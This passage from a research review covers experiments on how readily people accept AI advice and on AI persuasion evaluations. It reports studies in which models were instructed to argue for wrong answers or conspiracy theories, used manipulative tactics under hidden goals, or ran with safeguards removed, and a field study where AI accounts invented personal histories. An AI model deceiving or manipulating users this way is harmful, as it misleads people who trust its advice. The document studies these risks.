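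Jones and colleagues preregistered their main tests, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they analysed the data. Their other analyses were exploratory, which makes them more likely to pick up chance patterns. The preregistered tests showed that the always-right advisor was more persuasive than the always-wrong one when people received feedback, and that this gap was larger than it was without feedback. The position of the half-right advisor is less certain. With feedback, it changed people's confidence significantly less than the always-right advisor did, but the other differences were not significant.

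With feedback, people rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, even though most of them followed its last answer. They also couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them, and rated the two explanations about equally likely.

These two experiments took place at different times, so the two groups of students might have differed in other ways. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made the advisor's task harder. The fifth question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. About half the participants had conversations, and the rest saw only a bare answer from "the LLM Assistant". The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer:

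| | After four correct answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer, feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, almost half of the people who talked to the always-wrong advisor gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. Only about 3% would have switched by chance. Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of people, compared with 17% for bare answers, and a preregistered test confirmed the difference.

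The researchers expected a good record to help more in conversation, where an advisor can build rapport. With feedback, the switch rate was 46 points higher after a good record than after a bad one in conversation, and 19 points higher with bare answers. But the preregistered test compared odds, and it showed no significant difference between conversation and bare answers. The raw percentages imply that a good record multiplied the odds of switching by about 8 in conversation and 5 with bare answers. A secondary test based on confidence change showed a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). People may simply have learned that the advisor's answers were reliable, as they could with any gauge that had proved accurate.

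### AI advisors and human advisors

In the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited adults through Prolific and paired some of them as judge and advisor. Other judges talked to GPT-5, because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Human advisors also had to defend an assigned answer, whatever they believed. All 263 judges got feedback, and each judge's advisor was right on either all or half of the first four questions.

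Judges ended up choosing the AI's answer in 83% of trials and the human advisor's in 65%. These figures include trials in which the judge agreed with the advisor from the start, so they don't show how often judges switched answers. When judge and advisor disagreed on the first question, before the advisor had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of judges and the human advisors persuaded 50%.

A good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisors. On the last question, 90% of judges switched if the AI had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the rates were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly. This may be because the human advisors often defended correct answers badly. When defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less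 than a mile tall. The human advisors were strangers with no special knowledge of the questions, so the result doesn't show how the AI would compare with an expert.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI starts high and that experience can lower it but hardly raises it. The high switch rates on the first question support the claim that trust starts high, but the claim that experience hardly raises it is weaker. The preregistered test found no significant increase for the always-right AI between the first question (83%) and the last (90%). However, the AI usually defended a correct answer on the first question but did so only about half the time on the last. An exploratory comparison that allowed for this difference found an increase from 74% to 90%.

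The third experiment also suggests that trust can grow. The always-right advisor persuaded 67% of people who got feedback but 38% of those who didn't. Each group had at least 39 people, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the gap may reflect self-doubt, since the feedback also showed participants that two of their most confident answers had been wrong.

The switch rates in these experiments probably don't apply to chatbots in general. The participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, and each experiment used a single model. The experiments used questions that people do badly on, instructed the models to persuade, and paid no bonus for accuracy. In the first experiment, conversations lasted only 1.2 minutes on average, so participants may not have tried very hard to find mistakes. The comparisons between randomly assigned groups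 are more trustworthy than the rates.

### When true answers were more persuasive

The evidence on the truth advantage is mixed:

| Trials in which judge and advisor disagreed | Type of test | Switched to a true answer | Switched to a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, last question, people unsure | Preregistered | 76% | 82% |
| Experiments 1 and 2, first question, people confident | Exploratory | 84% | 57% |
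| Experiment 3, first four questions, conversation without feedback | Exploratory | 81% | 48% |
| Experiment 3, first four questions, bare answer without feedback | Exploratory | 25% | 32% |
| Experiment 4, last question, people confident, AI advisor | Preregistered | 78% | 63% |
| Experiment 4, last question, people confident, human advisor | Preregistered | 65% | 33% |

The preregistered tests found a clear truth advantage for human advisors. For the AI, they found none when people were unsure and a borderline one when people were confident (p = 0.06).

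Initial confidence explains much of the pattern. In an exploratory analysis of 677 disagreements with AI advisors from all four experiments, the estimated truth advantage was about 0.01 among people who were 50% confident and 0.17 among those who were 90% confident. Most of the increase came from people who started out right. Their predicted rate of switching to a false answer fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among people who started out wrong, the predicted rate of switching to the true answer fell only from 83% to 77%.

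The truth advantage seems to depend on the conversation, which gives someone who knows a little about the subject a chance to notice a bad argument. If people who started out right simply held their answers more firmly, they should also have resisted bare answers more than people who started out wrong, but they did not. This evidence is exploratory, and so few people followed bare answers that a difference would have been harder to see. Knowledge may also matter less than willingness to think. Self-rated expertise did not make people harder to persuade, but those who said they enjoy effortful thinking resisted slightly more.

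This truth advantage might not extend to natural errors. When the AI defended a false answer, it was arguing against the answer it would have given if asked neutrally, and sometimes it gave up. It conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it had a false answer to defend, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it had a true one. (All the concessions came from GPT-4.5.)

On the last question, human advisors persuaded 43% of judges when defending their own mistake, compared with 26% when they had answered correctly but had to defend the wrong answer. If the same is true of AI models, experiments that assign errors underestimate how persuasive a model's own mistakes are. This comparison is rough and exploratory, and people may find it harder than a model does to argue for something they don't believe.

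### How people judge advisors without feedback

In some earlier experiments, people could tell good advisors from bad ones without feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger found this when they asked people to date historical events and gave them a best guess and a range as advice. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, asked 46 people which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots. Over 500 trials, participants got advice from four simulated advisors. Two were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. The more accurate advisors had more influence, and feedback did not significantly change this.

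Those advisors differed in accuracy by only 20 percentage points, whereas the best and worst advisors in the GPT-4.5 experiments differed by 100 points. Participants in the earlier studies must have had cues that the conversations lacked or obscured.

One such cue is agreement. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use their own confident answers as a substitute for feedback. If a judge is sure she is right and the advisor disagrees, she concludes that the advisor is probably wrong and trusts it less next time. On a two-option question, if the judge is right with probability a, the advisor is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then:

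agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

In the dot task, people were right about 70% of the time, so we would expect them to agree with the better advisors on 62% of trials and with the worse ones on 54%. On trials where a judge has a 95% chance of being right, those rates rise to 77% and 59%. A judge can therefore tell the advisors apart much more easily if she pays most attention to the answers she is confident in.

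Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this cue by having every advisor agree with the participant on two of the first four questions and disagree on the other two. The participant had been very confident about all four. Even without this control, participants could have learned little from agreement. When a is 0.5, the formula gives an agreement rate of 50% whatever the advisor's accuracy. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who know more about a subject might notice an unreliable chatbot sooner than these participants did.

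Agreement can also mislead people. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied how often advisors agreed with the judge independently of their accuracy. Without feedback, people rated advisors who agreed more often as more competent. Accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings, though it had a small effect on the advisors' influence. A third experiment used equally accurate advisors, one of whom tended to agree when the judge was already confident. That advisor had the most influence without feedback and the least with it. An AI that shares its users' misconceptions could gain their trust in the same way.

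Which advisors people prefer also depends on the task. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, people without feedback preferred both accurate and agreeable advisors when they judged dots, but only agreeable ones when they estimated dates. With feedback, they strongly preferred accuracy.

Numerical advice can also contain clues to the advisor's quality. According to Jones and colleagues, Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested three that their participants might have used. A very wide range, such as 1100 to 2020, shows that the advisor is unsure. An estimate of 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution shows ignorance. An estimate of 1778, close to the true date of 1787, may fit something the judge half remembers. But on a two-option question, the only wrong answer is the other option, which may sound plausible, and a language model can explain away anything that seems odd about it.

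Participants in the dot task also met each of the four advisors about 100 times and could compare them. Those in the GPT-4.5 experiments met one advisor and had only four conversations before the final test. Results in the dot task did not change notably over the session, so being able to compare advisors may have mattered more than the number of encounters.

People in the second GPT-4.5 experiment noticed some of the errors. When the advisor disputed one of their first four answers, 53% switched if it was the always-wrong advisor and 83% if it was the always-right one. Afterwards, they estimated that the always-wrong advisor had made more mistakes. Yet on the fifth question, they followed both advisors equally often. They apparently rejected particular claims without concluding that the source was unreliable.

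### How feedback changes what an experiment measures

When judges get feedback, the switch rate reflects both how persuasive an error is and what judges have learned about the advisor. This can make a less accurate model's arguments look weaker than they are. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of judges when its earlier advice had always been right and 55% when it had been right half the time, although the model and its instructions were the same. If these had been two different models, a researcher might have concluded that one argued much better than the other.

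Feedback also makes trials dependent on one another. In the first experiment, the switch rate for the always-wrong advisor fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth. An average over those questions mixes how people treat a new advisor with how they treat one they have learned to distrust.

The order of right and wrong answers then affects the result. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an advisor quickly and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. Suppose the switch rate starts at 80%, falls by 20 points after each error that feedback reveals and rises by 5 points after each correct answer:

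| Order of advice | Switch rate on each question | Average for the two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, right, right | 80%, 60%, 40%, 45% | 70% |
| Right, right, wrong, wrong | 80%, 85%, 90%, 70% | 80% |

The same two errors seem more persuasive when they come last. Randomizing the order for each participant keeps either sequence from dominating the average, but responses will still depend on what came before, so the analysis should account for how many errors each person has already seen.

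Differences between questions can hide this learning. In the first experiment, the switch rate for the always-wrong advisor rose from 35% on the fourth question to 61% on the fifth, even though feedback had just revealed another mistake. The rate rose because people had been confident about the earlier questions and were unsure about the fifth, not because they had regained their trust in the advisor.

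Without feedback, people cannot learn the advisor's record from the answer key, but the model's behaviour can still change during a session. The researchers kept all five conversations in the model's context, and it conceded in 0.8% of first conversations and 9.0% of fifth ones. Later questions therefore did not quite test the same advisor. Leaving earlier conversations out of the context would prevent them from affecting the model.

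Whether to give participants feedback depends on the situation the experiment represents. A programmer who runs an AI's code may discover a mistake within seconds, so it makes sense to give feedback and measure how trust changes after each error. Someone who asks about history or diet may never find out that the answer was wrong, so an experiment without feedback is more realistic for those questions.

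## How existing AI persuasion evaluations compare

Most evaluations of AI persuasion measure how well a model changes people's minds when a researcher has told it to. People who ask a chatbot for help face a different risk, which is that it will give a wrong answer by mistake and persuade them to accept it. Tests of deliberate persuasion provide much of the evidence on how readily people accept false claims from a model, but we can't compare their scores directly with a WOA or a switch rate.

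Four recent projects cover most of the range. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and skilled people argue about British policy. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a model or another person tried to steer them. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested how Gemini 3 Pro influenced choices about policy, investments and health. The table compares them with the experiments by Jones and colleagues and with Yaniv's experiment on historical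 dates:

| | Correct answer? | Instruction to persuade? | Main measure | Comparison | Pay for accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No | Yes | Change in agreement (0–100) | Chat on a neutral topic; human persuaders | No |
| Costello and colleagues | Usually (most theories were false) | Yes | Change in belief (0–100) | The opposite argument | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Accuracy; share choosing the answer argued for | Taking the quiz alone; human persuaders | Yes |
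| Akbulut and colleagues | No | Yes | Belief strengthened or reversed; willingness to act | One-sided information cards | No |
| Jones and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Switch rate; confidence change | Bare answers; chance baseline | No |
| Yaniv | Yes | No | WOA | The judge's own initial answer | Yes |

### Changing opinions about policy

In the first of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed with a statement about British policy. People then discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, and the researchers subtracted its average from the results. Across all four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations.

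One group of human persuaders consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage was 5.6 points over the winners of an online persuasion tournament, 8.2 over randomly recruited people and, in a later experiment, 5.9 over professional canvassers.

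Much of this advantage seems to come from the amount of text. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. The restrictions changed both speed and length, so we can't tell which mattered more.

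People were poor at noticing false claims. Their impression that the other party had "lied or made things up" was barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. This matters for studies of ordinary mistakes because chatbots also tend to surround a wrong answer with many supporting statements. But the experiment had no correct answer to score, so it can't show whether people would have moved less toward a false conclusion than a true one.

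Instructions to persuade may also explain why two experiments on donations had different results. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, people found an AI advisor more convincing than a human one, but their donations did not change significantly. In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Claude had instructions to raise money, whereas the AI advisor in the lottery experiment mostly affirmed what people already planned. The sums also differed greatly, and it is easier to give away a few pence than part of the £97 in the lottery experiment.

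### Arguing for false claims

Costello and colleagues came closer to measuring how persuasive errors are. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. A model then argued either for or against the theory. Automated fact-checking classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Average belief in the theory started at 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The sizes of these changes were not statistically different, so the averages show no truth advantage. However, very large changes toward the truth were more common than very large changes away from it. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of people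 moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

This experiment had no group without a persuasive conversation, because earlier studies had found almost no change in such groups. Assuming the same here is reasonable, but the comparison between true and false depends on it. If people's belief would have fallen by 2 points anyway, the model's real effects were a rise of 15.6 points and a fall of 10.1. The 25.7-point gap between the two groups would be the same, since the researchers assigned people to them at random.

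Costello and colleagues then tested a simple safeguard by telling the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the previous experiment, the same model without this instruction raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theories and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against them. With the instruction, it raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were clearly false dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%.

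The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it instead. When it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as before. But it could still mislead people by picking true facts that supported the wrong conclusion and leaving out the context.

Telling a model to be truthful will probably do less against natural errors than against assigned ones. A model assigned an error to defend often has enough correct information to avoid the worst claims when given this instruction, but if the error is natural, the model was already trying to be accurate and the instruction may change nothing.

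Newer models differed mainly in whether they would argue for the theories. Belief rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 14.0 with GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. This is good behaviour, but we learn little from it about how persuasive GPT-5.2's own mistakes are. An evaluation that relies on assigned errors could give a model an excellent score for refusing to lie, even if people readily believe its honest mistakes.

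The quiz experiment produced a different result on the truth advantage. In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, 888 people each answered ten two-option questions involving trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person paid to persuade them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one.

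People working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the correct answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one, even though people were paid for accuracy. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

At first sight, the truth advantage is very large, since people chose the correct answer 82.4% of the time when Claude argued for it and the wrong answer only 44.9% of the time when Claude argued for that. But nobody gave an initial answer, and most people would have chosen the correct answer without help. We can use the group that worked alone to correct for this:

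wrong answers corrected = (82.4 − 70.2) / (100 − 70.2) = 12.2 / 29.8 ≈ 0.41

correct answers lost = (70.2 − 55.1) / 70.2 = 15.1 / 70.2 ≈ 0.22

The difference is about 0.19, roughly half the 0.375 obtained from the raw figures. The same calculation for a second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, gives 0.34 and 0.23, a difference of about 0.10. These values are only rough substitutes for switch rates because they are net changes. If some people rejected an answer merely because the persuader recommended it, the share who switched toward it was larger than the net change.

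Initial confidence may explain why a truth advantage appeared in the quiz but not in the average results for conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues deliberately chose theories that people were unsure about, whereas many quiz takers presumably knew some of the answers. Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only among people who were confident at the start.

Quiz takers also seem to have learned to distrust the models. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, the share who chose its answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, but the share did not fall significantly when Claude argued for the correct one. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer despite Claude's arguments followed it less afterwards (60.5%, compared with 72.6%). Some of this drop may be because better-informed people are more likely both to hold out once and to resist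 later, but that probably doesn't explain all of it, since Liu and colleagues found no such drop with human persuaders. The drop fits Pescetelli and Yeung's proposal that people use their own confident answers as a substitute for feedback.

### What AI companies test

"Web of Lies" was one of the earliest company tests and one of the closest to a judge-advisor experiment. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind included it in a 2024 set of tests for dangerous capabilities. A model argued for either the correct or the incorrect answer to a factual question, and the researchers measured how far people's beliefs moved. The first generation of Gemini models was much more persuasive when arguing for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Costello's findings with current models make that result hard to rely on.

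Anthropic and OpenAI focused on opinions. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic asked people how much they agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that Claude 3's arguments were about as persuasive as those by people. OpenAI used material from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Contractors judged how persuasive models' arguments seemed compared with human ones, and placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile. OpenAI didn't measure whether the arguments changed readers' minds.

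In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Anthropic had written in the October 2024 version of its own policy that persuasion was not yet well enough understood to include in its commitments.

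By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the capabilities that can trigger extra safeguards in September 2025. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, where severe harm can reasonably be expected. The company still calls this threshold exploratory. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cybersecurity as a capability to assess.

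Akbulut and colleagues describe the experiments behind Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. They recruited 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India for nine studies. Participants gave their view on a question, such as how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, using a 0–100 scale. About two-thirds then discussed the question with Gemini, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they left out those tactics and told it not to deceive people. The rest of the participants read cards that also favoured one side.

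Comparing Gemini with the cards is a strict test, because the reported effect would be zero if both persuaded equally many people, even if both had strongly influenced them. In the policy and finance studies, Gemini usually had more effect than the cards. It was less successful on health, where only the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences for fictional food supplements than the cards did.

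The frequency of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict persuasion. In the policy studies, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained such tactics when instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% otherwise, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded. Counting suspicious phrases therefore can't replace measuring people's answers.

This framework also doesn't fit natural errors well. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's ability to reason. By this definition, a model that miscalculates a dose and politely explains its answer isn't manipulating anyone, even if the patient believes it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of AI persuasion and deception, uses "persuasion" more broadly, partly because models told to change opinions are likely to mix fair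 and unfair methods. This definition comes closer to covering natural errors.

Some tests leave out human participants and check only whether a model will try to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that even the most cautious model in an August 2025 test attempted persuasion in about a quarter of cases on clearly harmful topics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 later came close to zero. Such tests are useful for evaluating safeguards against misuse, but a model can pass them and still give confident wrong answers to people who ask it for help.

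### Converting a shift in opinion into a weight of advice

The largest study of AI persuasion so far had more than 42,000 British participants and 19 models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that a conversation moved people's political attitudes by about 10 points on a 0–100 scale. Suppose a person starts at 50 and the model argues for a position at 100:

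WOA = (60 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.2

That is about half the average WOA of 0.39 from experiments on human advice-taking. The comparison is tempting, but it depends on several assumptions.

The conversion assumes that the model's advice is 100. But a model that argues for a policy rarely states a number, and someone might take its message to mean "this is a fairly good idea", or 70. The same 10-point shift, from 50 to 60, would then give a WOA of 10/20, or 0.5. The conversion also treats every point as equal, although going from 90 to 100 may require much stronger evidence than going from 50 to 60.

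Calculating WOA from the average starting point can also be misleading. Suppose one person starts at 20 and another at 80, and both move 10 points toward advice of 100. Their average starting point is 50, which gives a WOA of 10/50 = 0.2. But their individual WOAs are 10/80 = 0.125 and 10/20 = 0.5, which average 0.31. A researcher therefore can't accurately convert published averages to WOA without each person's answers.

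The last assumption is that people would not have moved without the persuasion. If a control group also moved 3 points in the same direction, only 7 of the 10 points came from the persuasion, and the WOA attributable to the model is 0.14.

Converting points to WOA can change a study's conclusion. In the first conspiracy experiment, people started at 55 on average, so they could move 45 points toward full belief or 55 toward full disbelief. The rise of 13.6 points is therefore a WOA of about 0.30, and the fall of 12.1 points is about 0.22. The model was about equally persuasive in both directions when measured in points, but more persuasive arguing for the conspiracy when measured as WOA. If people also started at about 55 when the model had to be truthful, the WOA would be 0.10 for the rise and 0.20 for the fall.

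Adjusting for how far people can move can also remove an apparent difference between them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement with the policy and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. If these people started at 30 and 70, the leads as fractions of the remaining distance to 100 would be 8.7/70 and 3.7/30, both about 0.12.

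Measures based on crossing the middle of the scale are more problematic. Akbulut and colleagues count a belief as reversed if it crosses 50 in the direction the model argued for. A move from 49 to 51 therefore counts, even though its WOA toward 100 is only 0.04, while a move from 0 to 49 doesn't, despite a WOA of 0.49. Using a similar measure, Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of initial opponents supported the policy after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups. Such a figure makes sense if the question is how people would vote, but it gives little information about how far their views moved.

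Points are the better unit for many questions. A policy question has no correct answer, and often no definite position that we could call the advice, but attitude studies can still detect influence on it. Tomaino began his research by asking whether AI's biases could eventually become people's own, and a test restricted to factual questions would miss most of that influence. Studies that instruct the AI to persuade also estimate what a propagandist, or a model with harmful goals, might achieve by trying, which a test of honest mistakes doesn't measure.

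Judge-advisor experiments are better suited to studying ordinary advice. They can use a model's natural errors, score true and false answers separately, and account for how far apart the judge's and advisor's answers were at the start. A 10-point shift takes the judge most of the way to a model's answer that was 12 points away, but only a ninth of the way to one that was 90 points away. An attitude study usually reports both as 10-point shifts.

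### Whether laboratory persuasion appears in the real world

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that elections don't show the effects we might expect if AI models out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models described five operations, none of which reached many real people.

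Some of this evidence is weak. Many things affect an election, so nobody could detect a one-point effect of advertising in a result that went the other way. Advertisements also differ from the conversations in the experiments. In the study of 42,000 people, conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than static messages, depending on the model.

The figures for text messages are more informative, and they don't contradict the laboratory results. Only 1.7% of voters replied, so if all of them had moved by 10 points, the average among everyone the campaign texted would have changed by only 0.17 points. Tadepalli gives a similar explanation. Participants in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, often don't hold their views strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source, whereas a campaign has to find people who will listen. Simon also thinks it is hard to get people's attention and even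 harder to change a view they already hold. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in Google DeepMind's studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

Tadepalli limits his argument to political and social media persuasion, and his explanation gives little reason to extend it to advice that people seek. The conditions that make the experiments unrealistic for political campaigns are normal when someone asks for advice. Someone who asks a chatbot how to treat a burn has already given it her attention, probably has no firm view, and trusts the chatbot enough to use it.

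Elections would also be a poor place to look for the effects of mistakes. A campaign pushes everyone in the same direction, so its success should appear as a swing in the vote. Natural errors mislead different people about different things, such as a drug dose or a tax form, so they could mislead millions of people without changing any national average.

One field experiment gives some support to this distinction. Researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on ChangeMyView, where people ask for arguments against their opinions. Linch reports that the model's accounts changed people's minds at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users, while OpenAI's contractors had rated the model's written arguments at the 78th percentile. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is based on changed minds and the second on ratings of texts. The accounts also invented personal histories,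 including that of a rape victim, and the researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry. The experiment does suggest that AI can persuade people outside the laboratory when they have asked for arguments. Linch still gives real-world effects more weight than experiments, and puts current AI persuasion as a whole between an average person and an average professional.

People who seek advice outside the laboratory can check it, which is a stronger reason to doubt that laboratory results apply to them. They can consult a doctor, run the code or wait a day before acting. Experiments usually prevent this, which could make errors look more persuasive than they are. Other differences could make errors look less persuasive than they are. Liu and colleagues warned participants that the other party's input "may or may not be helpful", while regular users may have seen the model give hundreds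 of correct answers. Field data on what people do after receiving a wrong answer would help settle which effect is larger, but the election results can't provide such data.

The effects of persuasion also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on their attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This fading makes a single conversation months before an election much less valuable to a political campaign, but it offers less protection against bad advice, because people often act on advice the same day. If a rater marks a wrong answer as correct, her rating affects the model's training even if she no longer believes the answer a month later.

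## Designing an evaluation of a model's errors

The main goal of such an evaluation is to find out which of two models shifts people's answers further toward its own when it is wrong. The design below is an illustration that nobody has run, and its results are invented. It shows what each part of the study contributes and how many participants the study would need.

### Questions, advice and groups

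Participants estimate quantities in photographs, such as the number of coins in a jar or people in a crowd. Before the experiment, models A and B each make 20 estimates for every one of several hundred photographs and explain each estimate. The researcher keeps 80 photographs on which both models sometimes come within 5% of the truth and sometimes miss by at least 30%, and selects one right and one wrong message from each model for each photograph. The wrong messages are all errors the models made without being told to, and they are no more common on hard photographs than on easy ones because every photograph has both right and wrong advice. This selection leaves out mistakes that a model makes every time, so the researcher should test a few of those and report them separately.

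Each participant estimates 20 of the photographs, chosen at random, with right advice for ten and wrong advice for ten. Nobody gets feedback. The researcher pays for the accuracy of one of each pair of answers, chosen at random, and leaves the models' confidence as it is, because the aim is to measure errors as users see them. Each participant is randomly paired with one model and one of three arms, or versions of the procedure:

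- In the no-advice arm, people answer twice and see no advice.
- In the bare-answer arm, they see the model's number and know that it comes from an AI.
- In the explanation arm, they also see the model's own explanation.

Each participant is assigned to one model and one arm, because someone who has read good explanations from model A might give more weight to a number that model B gives without an explanation. Each participant sees both right and wrong advice, so someone who follows all of it raises the scores for both equally. The last experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also varied the type of explanation between participants and the correctness of the advice within each participant.

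The difference between the bare-answer and no-advice arms measures the effect of seeing an AI's number, including any anchoring. The difference between the explanation and bare-answer arms measures the added effect of the model's reasons and how sure they sound.

The no-advice arm is necessary because people may improve their estimates just by looking again. In this arm, the researcher still draws a message for each photograph but keeps it hidden, then measures how far people's estimates move toward it. Suppose a jar holds 100 coins and a judge changes her estimate from 80 to 90 on second thought. She moved 50% of the way toward a hidden right answer of 100, but only 15% of the way toward a hidden wrong answer of 145. Without this arm, a researcher would mistake her second thoughts for a truth advantage of 0.35. A no-advice arm can also show that advice had no detectable effect, as in the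 lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues.

A study of errors needs correct advice as much as wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate, but only because people followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and it was usually right.

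The same experiment shows how to test whether a cue misleads people. Some participants also saw two separate assessments by the AI, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two assessments agreed. People still followed the AI more when they saw agreement, and seeing disagreement did not change their decisions.

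### The regression equation

The analysis uses the regression by Rebholz and colleagues, rearranged so that it predicts how far each person moves:

final answer − initial answer = ω × (advice − initial answer) + ε

Here ω is the weight on the advice and ε is unexplained movement. In the no-advice arm, "advice" means the hidden message. The weight depends on the condition, the person and the photograph:

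ω = β₀ + β₁Right + β₂B + β₃Bare + β₄None
+ β₅(Right × B) + β₆(Right × Bare) + β₇(Right × None) + β₈(B × Bare) + β₉(B × None)
+ β₁₀(Right × B × Bare) + β₁₁(Right × B × None)
+ α(person) + α(photograph) + γ(photograph) × B

Right is 1 for right advice and 0 for wrong advice. B is 1 for model B and 0 for model A. Bare is 1 in the bare-answer arm and 0 elsewhere, and None is 1 in the no-advice arm and 0 elsewhere. The products are interactions, which measure how much the effect of one variable depends on another.

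When all four variables are 0, a person is reading model A's explanation of a wrong answer, so β₀ is the weight on those answers. Changing only the model adds β₂. This coefficient answers the main question, because it is the difference between the weights people give to the two models' explained wrong answers. Two of the interactions help to interpret it:

- β₅ is model B's truth advantage minus model A's, both with explanations.
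- β₈ is the gap between the two models' wrong answers when people see bare numbers, minus the same gap when they see explanations.

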